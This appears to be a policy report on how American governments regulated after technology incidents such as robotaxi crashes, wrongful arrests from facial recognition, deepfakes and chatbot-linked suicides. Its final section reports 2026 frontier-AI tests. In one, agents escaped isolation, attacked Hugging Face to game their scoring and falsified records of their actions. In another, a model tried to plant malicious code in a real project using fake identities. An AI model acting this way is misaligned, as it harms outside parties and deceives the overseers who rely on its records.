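| Alarm over gene splicing in Cambridge, 1976, without an accident | NIH, two weeks before the city's moratorium | Small, since the city built on the NIH guidelines | Guidelines tied to research grants, but no general law | The city's ordinance is still in force |
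| ChoicePoint breach, 2005 | California, whose law took effect in 2003 | Moderate, with a shared model but different details | Laws for veterans' data and health records, but no general law | All 50 states have their own breach laws |

These four cases were chosen because state rules survived, so they can't prove why the rules survived. But comparing them with the four overrides makes some explanations more likely than others.

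State rules did best when they covered different matters from federal rules. California decided whether reactors would be built and left their safety to the federal government, and coastal states made polluters pay without regulating how ships were operated. When Washington State regulated the same things as the Coast Guard, it lost in court. By this standard, a state law that lets people sue over harm from an AI system would be safer from preemption than one that sets its own tests for models already under federal testing.

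State rules also seem more likely to survive if companies can comply in one state without changing what they do elsewhere. A reactor or a laboratory stays in one state, and a company can send an extra letter only to its customers in Ohio. But a tanker crew trained to meet one state's rules takes that training to every port. Rules on how developers train frontier AI models resemble the crew rules in this respect. This is only a tendency, since California's emission standards survived even though they changed the cars themselves, and Burbank's curfew on jets did not survive even though it affected one airport.

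State data breach laws followed a common model, and a company could often comply with them all by following the strictest. That reduced the need for preemption, but banks and software companies still wanted a single federal law. Similar pressure later led Congress to override state food-labeling rules, after the two leaders of one Senate committee agreed on a compromise. No one reached such a compromise on data breaches, where several committees had jurisdiction and preemption was itself one of the main disputes.

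## What did self-driving car crashes do to regulation?

Self-driving cars provide the longest record of how American governments respond to AI accidents. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged another pedestrian along a San Francisco street. In November 2026 California barred Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, from running driverless cars on its freeways. Congress was considering bills to override state rules before the 2018 crash, and it still hasn't passed one.

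### When the driver is part of the car

By custom, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate driving. A 1966 law lets the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags. Carmakers certify their own compliance without waiting for approval, and the agency can order a recall if it later finds a defect. If a federal standard covers some aspect of a car's performance, any state standard for that aspect must be identical. States license drivers, write traffic laws and decide who pays after a crash.

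Driving software is both driver and equipment, so for a robotaxi company an ordinary traffic law is also a requirement about how its product performs. If a state requires everyone to stop for a school bus with flashing lights, the company may have to change software that it uses in every state.

No federal standard covers how well self-driving software must drive, which has left states plenty of room to regulate it. California requires a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before a company can test cars without a driver or offer them to the public. The federal government requires no such approval for ordinary cars.

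Even traffic tickets were designed for human drivers. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Under a 2024 state law, police can send the company a "notice of noncompliance" instead, starting in July 2026.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

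Uber was testing in Arizona partly because the state had few requirements for testing. In December 2016, California's DMV revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company refused to apply for a permit, and Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, publicly welcomed the cars to his state. Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg's death, and the company closed its Arizona program in May 2018.

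The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't make rules, published its findings in late 2019. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and with each change it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. It never identified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. Once a collision was imminent, the software waited a second before braking, which was meant to prevent false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the software was driving.

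The board found that the probable cause was the inattention of the operator, who had been looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

Two preemption bills were pending in Congress when Herzberg died. The House had passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote in September 2017. It would have stopped states from regulating the design, construction or performance of self-driving cars unless their rules matched federal ones. It would also have let each manufacturer exempt as many as 100,000 cars a year from federal standards, up from 2,500. A Senate committee approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, that October.

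The Senate bill had stalled before the crash, so the crash doesn't fully explain why neither bill became law. Senator Dianne Feinstein had objected to passing the Senate bill quickly, and on March 14, four days before the crash, she and four other Democrats sent its sponsors a list of complaints. They objected that the bill would displace state safety rules even if no federal rules replaced them, and that companies could force injured people into private arbitration. The sponsors failed to attach a revised version to other legislation that December, and both bills expired in January 2019.

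The crash gave opponents a death to cite, which may have made a compromise harder. It did not create the opposition.

### What Cruise left out

In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission voted 3–1 to let Waymo and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise run paid robotaxis throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected, and the fire department had recorded robotaxis getting in its way dozens of times. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and the company agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet.

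On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian in downtown San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise braked but struck her and stopped with her underneath. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries, and the human driver fled.

Cruise's statements to regulators damaged the company as much as the crash itself. Its staff showed officials a video the next day but didn't mention the dragging. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that employees had meant to show the whole recording, but connection problems interrupted it in some meetings. The lawyers also found that employees had chosen to rely on the video rather than describe what happened.

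The DMV obtained the full footage on October 13 and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, citing both the danger to the public and the company's misrepresentation. Cruise then stopped driverless service nationwide.

In 2024, Cruise paid California's utilities commission $112,500 and NHTSA $1.5 million, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. These penalties, roughly $2.1 million in total, were trivial compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits did far more damage. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

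### Cities without authority

San Francisco had no power to suspend Cruise. California's vehicle code applies statewide, and a city can't make its own rules on matters the code covers unless the code expressly allows it. The DMV decides whether a driverless car is safe enough for public roads, and the utilities commission decides whether it can carry paying passengers. The city could complain to both agencies, as it did before the August vote, but neither had to agree. A 2024 bill to give cities some authority died in the state Assembly.

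The city's position has hardly changed since. In October 2025, a Waymo killed KitKat, a popular cat who lived at a corner market, and a San Francisco supervisor responded by proposing a resolution asking the state to let county voters decide whether to allow robotaxis. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the city took its concerns to Congress in July 2026 because of traffic jams on Independence Day and earlier malfunctions during a power outage. City leaders backed a bill by Representative Kevin Mullin to set national standards for how self-driving cars behave around emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). The city went to Congress because the state wouldn't let it make its own rules, whereas in the common account of AI politics it is companies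 that go there, to escape local rules.

San Diego has asked for the same powers. Its city council called for more safeguards in September 2026, after months of news about robotaxis impeding first responders (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). Local transport officials repeated the request in November after an incident at a trolley station (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*).

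In 2017, Texas went further than California by expressly barring its cities from regulating self-driving cars, but the state itself required little of the companies. In 2025 it passed a law, effective in spring 2026, that requires them to get state authorization. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) presents the law alongside two Waymo incidents from 2026, one involving an attempt to drive the wrong way in a carpool lane and the other involving floodwater. Both happened after the law was passed, so neither can have prompted it.

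A city measure can also fail without state intervention. In October 2026, the Minneapolis city council approved a requirement for human monitors in driverless taxis, but the mayor vetoed it. The council failed to override the veto, though supporters plan to try again, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026).

### Waymo and the freeway ban

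Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has had no accident as notorious as Cruise's, but regulators have acted on repeated errors that Waymo thought it had fixed.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus. Waymo finished updating its software that November and filed a recall in December. But most of the incidents NHTSA had counted happened after the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which draws on the agency's filing. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. Waymo says it has had no citations for driving around stopped school buses since March.

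Waymo's problems in construction zones followed a similar pattern. The company stopped its freeway rides in May 2026 and recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June, after several had driven past ramp closures into work sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). It resumed freeway rides later in the year. On November 5, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

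The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on November 11, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". The agency wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the restriction, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

The order applies only in California, but Waymo chose to stop freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin too. One state agency had in effect changed the service in three other states, without a federal rule or a similar law in those states. Waymo kept its robotaxis running on ordinary streets.

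| First incident | State action | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, March 18, 2018 | Governor suspends testing | 8 days |
| Cruise, October 2, 2023 | DMV suspends driverless permits | 22 days |
| Waymo, November 5, 2026 | DMV bars driverless freeway operations | 6 days |

None of these responses needed a new law. The theory of policy windows concerns legislatures, which may not meet until public interest has faded, but an official who already has the power to suspend a company can act within days. The Cruise suspension took longest partly because the DMV didn't have the full video for the first 11 days.

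### What mandatory crash reporting added

NHTSA began requiring crash reports in June 2021, through an order that needed no new act of Congress. A company must report a crash that causes serious enough harm or damage if its automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Companies originally had to report the most serious crashes within a day, but NHTSA extended the deadline to five days in 2025. California had required collision reports from companies testing self-driving cars since 2014.

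The federal order required Cruise to file a written report the day after the crash, and Cruise left out the dragging. The order made that omission itself punishable, so NHTSA and federal prosecutors only had to show that the report was incomplete or false, not that the car had driven badly.

The reports also help outsiders check safety claims, but the order doesn't require companies to report miles driven, so the reports alone can't be used to calculate crash rates. Waymo publishes its mileage and claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That could be true even if its cars handle construction zones badly, since a rare but dangerous weakness can have little effect on the average over all its driving.

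The biggest gap in crash reporting is that it misses incidents without a crash, such as a robotaxi passing a school bus without hitting a child. Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries, yet it helped bring about the strictest action any state has taken against the company. Regulators learned about some of the most consequential incidents from videos, which is a haphazard way to find near misses. California's reporting law for frontier AI partly avoids this problem by requiring reports of some kinds of deception by a model even when nobody is hurt.

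### Did crashes speed up preemption or stall it?

Companies wanted federal preemption before a self-driving car had killed any pedestrian, so crashes can't be the original reason for their campaign. They have objected throughout to a patchwork of state rules. In January 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) supported a new version of the House bill partly because it would prevent states from having different rules.

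The new bill would set federal safety standards, preempt state laws and allow cars without steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House subcommittee approved it 12 to 11 on February 10. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had cosponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted no but still expected an eventual agreement, Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported.

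Safety was part of the dispute over the bill. A Waymo had recently struck a student near a Santa Monica elementary school, and safety advocates thought Congress was moving faster than the technology's record justified. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that a draft required less crash reporting than NHTSA already did. But unions also opposed the bill, and Carney (2026) blames trial lawyers who profit from car accidents for blocking robot cars. Both groups would have had reasons to oppose the bill even without robotaxi crashes.

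Driverless trucks fared better. On May 22, 2026, the House Transportation Committee voted 62–2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transportation bill. According to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), the bill confirms that existing federal preemption of state truck-safety laws covers driverless trucks too. In return, manufacturers would have to show that their trucks are at least as safe as human-driven ones. The bill would also formalize NHTSA's crash reporting and require a human on board when a vehicle carries hazardous materials or mainly children.

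Fu and Phillips-Robins found this kind of deal, federal safety rules in exchange for uniformity, in earlier preemption laws. The lopsided vote is weaker evidence of support for preemption than it looks, since members were also voting for roads and bridges. Still, a committee approved preemption with safety rules despite Waymo's problems that spring.

Crashes seem to have made preemption harder to pass without strong federal rules, and none appears to have brought a preemption law closer. But they weren't the main obstacle. The decisive objections in 2018 came before the death in Tempe, and the 12–11 vote came nine months before the freeway ban.

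Neither bill has become law. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles the SELF DRIVE Act, still had no bipartisan agreement on it in June. The full House has not voted on the BUILD America 250 Act, and Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, thought a vote was unlikely before the new Congress. Lawmakers instead extended the current transportation law until December 11, 2026, according to Wilson (2026), in *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*.

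Any bill that hasn't passed by early January will expire, and Democrats will then take control of the House. Rick Larsen, the Democrat in line to lead the Transportation Committee, wants to use the BUILD America 250 Act as the starting point for the next bill. That makes preemption for driverless trucks more likely to return than preemption for robotaxis, which falls under a different, more divided committee.

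## How did wrongful arrests, deepfakes and chatbot deaths become state and city law?

No agency issues permits for chatbots, deepfake apps or the face-matching software that police use. Governments therefore couldn't respond to harm from these tools by suspending a permit, the way California did with robotaxis. They mostly passed laws or went to court instead.

### Facial recognition: bans before the first known victim

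Facial recognition software compares a photo, often from a security camera, with a database and returns photos of the people who look most similar. Yu and Wessler of the ACLU point out that most or all of these people are innocent, even when the software works as designed. A witness who then sees one of them in a photo lineup may well pick that person because of the resemblance.

San Francisco passed the first city ban on police use of facial recognition in May 2019. *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (Mehrotra, 2019) traces the ban to the false arrest of Denise Green. But Green's case, in 2009, involved a license-plate reader. It misread one digit, and officers stopped her at gunpoint because they thought her car was stolen. The city was reacting to police surveillance in general, and it banned facial recognition before anyone had publicly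 reported a wrongful arrest caused by it.

The first such report came on June 24, 2020, when the *New York Times* reported that Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams that January, in front of his wife and daughters, for a theft he didn't commit. Boston's city council voted unanimously for a ban the same day, and councilors cited his arrest, according to VentureBeat (2020). The EFF, a digital rights group, said the timing was no coincidence. But the proposal was clearly well advanced by then, since the EFF had already testified on it and persuaded the council to make three changes. The Williams case may have made Boston's vote easier, but it can't explain the bans that nine other American cities had already passed.

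In New Orleans, a news report helped get a bill passed. The city council had repeatedly delayed a surveillance ordinance for a year. It passed a ban on facial recognition a month after a local news site reported that police had been using the technology despite years of denials (The Lens, *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*, 2020). This fits Kingdon's theory well, since the ordinance was ready when the report revealed a problem it could address.

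### Crime reopened the argument

About two dozen state and local governments restricted facial recognition from 2019 through 2021, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022). Several soon loosened those restrictions. In July 2022, after homicide reports had risen 67% over two years, the New Orleans council voted 4–2 to let police request facial recognition searches when investigating violent crimes. Virginia replaced its year-old ban on local police use with a requirement that the software score at least 98% accuracy in a federal test. California let its ban on using the software with police body cameras expire in January 2023.

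Crime was one reason. Another was that federal testing had found the software was becoming more accurate, which weakened the argument about racial bias. Companies had also organized. They had little input into Virginia's original ban, but their lobbyists came prepared the following year. The former delegate behind the ban said the companies wanted a model for defeating bans elsewhere.

A private camera network in New Orleans can send officers live alerts when it recognizes a face. A 2025 proposal before the city council would have expanded the use of such alerts, but its sponsor withdrew it that August, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

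States have meanwhile tended to limit facial recognition without banning it. Laperruque (2025), in *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, counted 15 states with limits on police use at the end of 2024, up from 12 in 2022. Their main rules differ considerably, and some states have more than one:

| Rule | Number of states |
|---|---|
| A match can't be the sole basis for an arrest | 7 |
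| Police may search only when investigating serious crimes | 6 |
| Prosecutors or police must tell defendants about the search | 5 |
| Police need a warrant, probable cause or a court order | 4 |
| The software must meet testing or accuracy standards | 2 |

The most common rule, that police need more than a match to make an arrest, is also one of the weakest. In Williams's case, police could say they had more than a match because they had shown a photo lineup to someone who then picked him. Under the 2024 settlement of his lawsuit, Detroit police now need independent evidence before they put a matched person in a lineup. That rule was designed to prevent a repeat of what happened to Williams, but it took four years to get. Indiana has written a similar requirement into state law.

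### Did the arrests lead to state laws?

In April 2026, Yu and Wessler listed 14 known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition, which allows a rough comparison between states. Up to the end of 2024, the mistakes on their list involved investigators in eight states: Arizona, Florida, Louisiana, Maryland, Michigan, Missouri, Nevada and New Jersey. Only two of these states (25%) had limits on police use of the technology by then, and New Jersey's came from a court ruling. Of the other 42 states, 13 (31%) had limits. Michigan had three of the arrests and no state law limiting police use. Montana and Utah, the first states to pass laws specifically requiring a warrant, had none of the arrests.

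This comparison can't rule out an effect, because legislators can react to an arrest in another state, and many cases became public late. Maryland investigators used a false match to get warrants for Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma, who spent six months in jail after her arrest in June 2021. The ACLU publicized her case only in 2026. According to Yu and Wessler, police had concealed the search from the court that issued the warrant. A wrongful arrest like this fails Birkland's test for a focusing event, because even the victim may not know that software was involved.

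Congress has passed no general rule. The day after the Williams story appeared, two Democratic senators introduced a bill to ban federal police from using facial recognition and to press states to do the same (Tech Brew, 2020). One of them had introduced a similar bill that February. In September 2026, five House Democrats revived the idea with a bill that would require explicit permission from Congress for any federal biometric surveillance (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). This version seems unlikely to become law soon, since no Republican sponsor was named.

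### A robocall made to provoke a law

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call that used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, later admitted organizing it. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024), he said he wanted to publicize the dangers of AI and spur lawmakers to act. The call was a case of misuse rather than an accident, and if Kramer's account of his motive is true, he created a focusing event deliberately.

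New Hampshire did pass a law on political deepfakes that August, but a draft of State of New Hampshire's *Requiring a disclosure of deceptive artificial intelligence usage in political advertising* (2024) is dated October 23, 2023, three months before the call. Legislators formally introduced the bill in December. It requires a disclosure on deceptive AI content in political advertising within 90 days of an election and lets candidates sue over deepfakes of themselves.

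The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined Kramer $6 million under an existing law on caller ID. In February 2024 it also ruled that an older restriction on robocalls covered AI-generated voices, a subject it had begun examining the previous November. A jury acquitted Kramer of all state charges in June 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

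Other states also moved quickly. Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* found that five states had laws on election deepfakes before 2024 and that 20 more had passed them by the time Montana did in 2025. The robocall probably helped, but many of these laws might have passed without it, because 2024 was a presidential election year and convincing voice and image generators had only recently become cheap.

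By July 2026, 31 states had passed election deepfake laws. They differ in three main ways, which MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* sets out:

- *Ban or label.* Most states allow a deepfake if it carries a disclaimer. Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas prohibit deceptive ones even with a label, although Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) counts Oregon among the states that only require disclosure.
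- *Timing.* Ninety days before an election is the most common period. Texas covers 30 days, and Maryland's ban applies all year.
- *Detail.* Colorado requires hidden data in the file that names the tool and the time of creation. Other states accept a simple statement.

Courts have been a bigger obstacle to these laws than Congress. Judges permanently blocked California's and Hawaii's laws for violating the First Amendment, leaving 29 in effect. The remaining laws don't seem to have made disclosure normal. *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI by October 11, and that more than 70% didn't disclose it. Some of the undisclosed videos may have run in states that didn't require a label.

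### Sexual deepfakes: the exception in Congress

Sexual deepfakes put a real person's face on a naked body or in a sexual scene. Celebrities were the usual targets until apps made the technique easy enough for teenagers to use. In October 2023, girls at high schools in Westfield, New Jersey, and Aledo, Texas, learned that male classmates had made such images of them. MultiState's *States Address the Alarming Proliferation of Nonconsensual Sexual Deepfakes* describes parents, school officials and lawmakers calling for new laws after such incidents.

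Virginia had already extended its law on "revenge porn", the sharing of intimate images without consent, to deepfakes in 2019. Most states had similar laws that they could amend by adding a few words about AI, which was much easier than inventing a new kind of regulation. The number of states with laws on sexual deepfakes rose from 32 to 45 in the first half of 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025), and reached 46 by January 2026.

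These laws vary by state. Public Citizen counted two-thirds of states as protecting the general public and four more as protecting only minors. Louisiana wrote a separate deepfake law, while California amended existing ones. Some laws rely on prosecutors, and others also let victims sue.

Congress acted on intimate deepfakes, and the link to an incident is unusually clear. Elliston Berry, one of the Aledo students, was 14 when the images spread. Her family struggled for months to get Snapchat to remove them, until the office of Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, intervened. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. The House passed it 409–2 in April 2025, and President Trump signed it that May. A House Democrat had proposed a different federal bill on intimate deepfakes in May 2023, before the Aledo incident, but its main remedy was a lawsuit,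 while the Take It Down Act addressed the difficulty Berry's family had in getting the images removed.

The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Major platforms, including Meta and Snap, supported the act. Free-speech groups warned that people could misuse the removal process to take down lawful material. Axios reports that advocates now complain that removals are inconsistent.

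WashU Law's *Non-Consensual Intimate Images (Revenge Porn and Deepfakes)* notes that the act does not preempt the state laws. An incident led to state laws and then to a federal one, much as in the common account of AI politics, but companies accepted the federal law without getting relief from state laws in return. That was probably easy for them because the duty to remove an image is much the same everywhere, and most of the criminal penalties fall on the people who post the images.

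### Teenagers who confided in chatbots

A companion chatbot is a program that people talk to as a friend, partner or confidant. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an emotional and sexualized relationship and had not responded properly when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

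Character.AI expressed condolences and added safety features, but argued in court that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground. The company later barred users under 18 from open-ended chats. In January 2026 it and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts, given him dangerous information and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI expressed sympathy and acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In its court filing, it denied causing his death and said that he had violated its terms by getting around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him to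 seek help more than 100 times.

Garcia and Raine's father, Matthew, testified before a US Senate subcommittee on September 16, 2025. The California legislature had already passed SB 243, its companion-chatbot bill, a few days earlier. The full order of events was:

1. February 2024: Setzer dies.
2. October 2024: Garcia's lawsuit makes his death widely known.
3. January 2025: State Senator Steve Padilla introduces SB 243.
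4. April 2025: Raine dies.
5. August 2025: His parents sue.
6. September 2025: The legislature passes SB 243, and the parents testify in Washington.
7. October 2025: Governor Gavin Newsom signs it.

SB 243 is therefore more plausibly a response to an incident than New Hampshire's deepfake law. Padilla introduced it three months after Garcia's lawsuit, and Garcia campaigned for it. Raine's death came too late to prompt the bill, but the lawsuit over his death put pressure on legislators just before the final votes.

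The law applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Because this definition depends on what a system can do, it may cover general-purpose products like ChatGPT as well as services sold as companions. A company must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. When it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take steps to keep the chatbot from showing them sexually explicit images. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

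Even after two widely publicized deaths, California enacted the more moderate version of its companion chatbot rules. Legislators removed from SB 243 a ban on features that reward users unpredictably to keep them talking. On the day Newsom signed that bill, he vetoed a stricter one, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared that it would amount to a total ban for minors.

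New York had acted first, in its May 2025 budget. Its law also requires a suicide protocol, but the reminders go to users of every age, and only the attorney general can enforce the law. Utah regulated mental health chatbots that spring, and in August Illinois barred AI from providing therapy. Washington and Oregon passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026, and Washington's law also restricts techniques meant to keep children emotionally attached. In April 2026, 25 states were considering chatbot laws, according to *Citizens Group Says 25 States Are Eyeing AI Chatbot Laws* (Hanson, 2026). A developer could probably meet most of these requirements by giving every user the strictest state's reminders and protections, but it would still face different kinds of lawsuits in different states.

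### Attorneys general didn't wait for chatbot laws

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. Their central allegation is that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. It also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits over alleged harms.

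The states still have to prove their claims, including that ChatGPT contributed to the harm. That may be hard, because a person who confides suicidal thoughts to a chatbot may already have been in serious danger. The allegation about marketing could be easier to prove, because it concerns what OpenAI told customers and what it knew at the time. It also fits consumer-protection laws that long predate chatbots. A federal law that displaced only AI-specific state rules might therefore end SB 243 but allow lawsuits like these to continue.

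### Why red and blue states both acted

Many Republican and Democratic states have passed these laws. Forty-six states have laws on sexual deepfakes, so at least 27 of the 31 states Trump won in 2024 and at least 15 of the 19 he lost must have one. Thirty-one states have laws on election deepfakes, including at least 12 that he won. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general from both parties signed a letter warning AI companies not to harm children.

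These laws passed partly because the victims are easy to identify and few people will defend what happened to them. Legislators can also present the laws as extensions of what states already do, such as prosecuting sex crimes, running elections and policing false advertising. A conservative who dislikes regulating technology can still vote to punish someone who makes a fake naked picture of a classmate. Politicians also have a personal interest in restricting election deepfakes, since they could be targets themselves.

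Limits on facial recognition have support from both civil libertarians on the left and conservatives who distrust government surveillance, which may be why Montana and Utah have some of the strictest rules. But police, who are trusted and well organized, oppose limits, and when crime rises they can point to its victims. No comparable group defends people who make deepfakes. Chatbot companies do have lobbyists, but the companies can accept reminders and crisis referrals far more easily than a ban.

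The laws also require relatively little of developers. A company might be able to comply with SB 243, for example, by changing how its chatbot responds to users in distress, without retraining its most capable model or delaying a release. Supporters of preemption therefore give up little of what they want by promising to leave such laws in place.

In May 2025, House Republicans made the first major preemption proposal, a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulated AI. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, judged that the ban might have voided laws in New York, Connecticut and Utah that limit what social media companies can do to children, though these laws were probably not its targets. The House text exempted criminal penalties, so states could have kept jailing people for sexual deepfakes. But the exemption would not have protected laws that depend on civil lawsuits,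 such as SB 243, and the Senate's version dropped it.

This let opponents describe a vote for preemption as a vote against protecting children, an argument that worked in both parties. Later proposals usually exempted child safety, and President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws called for federal legislation with the same exemption. The exemption removes the most damaging objection and leaves the rules on model development open to preemption.

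The limits of an exemption for child safety are unclear. SB 243 requires a suicide protocol for users of every age, so the exemption might preserve the law's reminders for minors but not that protocol for adults. It probably wouldn't preserve limits on facial recognition or election deepfakes. It also gives states a reason to describe more of their AI rules as protection for children. In 2026, Utah legislators put child-protection plans and safety rules for frontier developers into one bill, which the White House opposed.

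## What did the frontier AI incidents of 2026 change?

The best-known frontier AI incidents of 2026 happened during tests of how well models can hack. In July, agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked companies and programmers who had no part in the tests. By early December the attacks had led to a Senate hearing, several bills and at least two lawsuits, but Congress had passed no law in response.

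### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI tested whether tens of thousands of AI agents could exploit software flaws. Each agent had its own task, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorized message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within five days. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

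These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that many of the agents had been given tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. These agents looked for ways to cheat the automated scoring, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

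Agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small.

Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone, so the break-in was an accident as defined in section 1. Much of the response has been about whether OpenAI was still at fault.

### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident that month. Its staff had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off their safeguards against hacking, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). UK AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17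 of the 19 unauthorized actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake online identities to help persuade its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no real-world harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

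The institute admitted that its own "evaluation design choices" had partly enabled the incident, according to The Record. It was also unsure at first whether the agent understood that its actions were real. In October it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), which describes a replay of the scenario in which telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. That makes it harder to argue that the model mistook reality for a game, although a model that suspects a test may not believe what the testers tell it.

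### How the two incidents score

| Birkland's criterion | Hugging Face | UK test |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes | Yes |
| Relatively rare | Yes, at the time | Less so, as the third such disclosure in about two weeks |
| Does harm, or shows that worse is possible | Both | No damage found, but it shows that worse is possible |
| Falls on a particular place or community | Weakly, on one company and its users | Weakly, on a few open-source developers |
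| Officials and the public learn at the same time | Roughly | Not in Britain, where the tester was part of the government |

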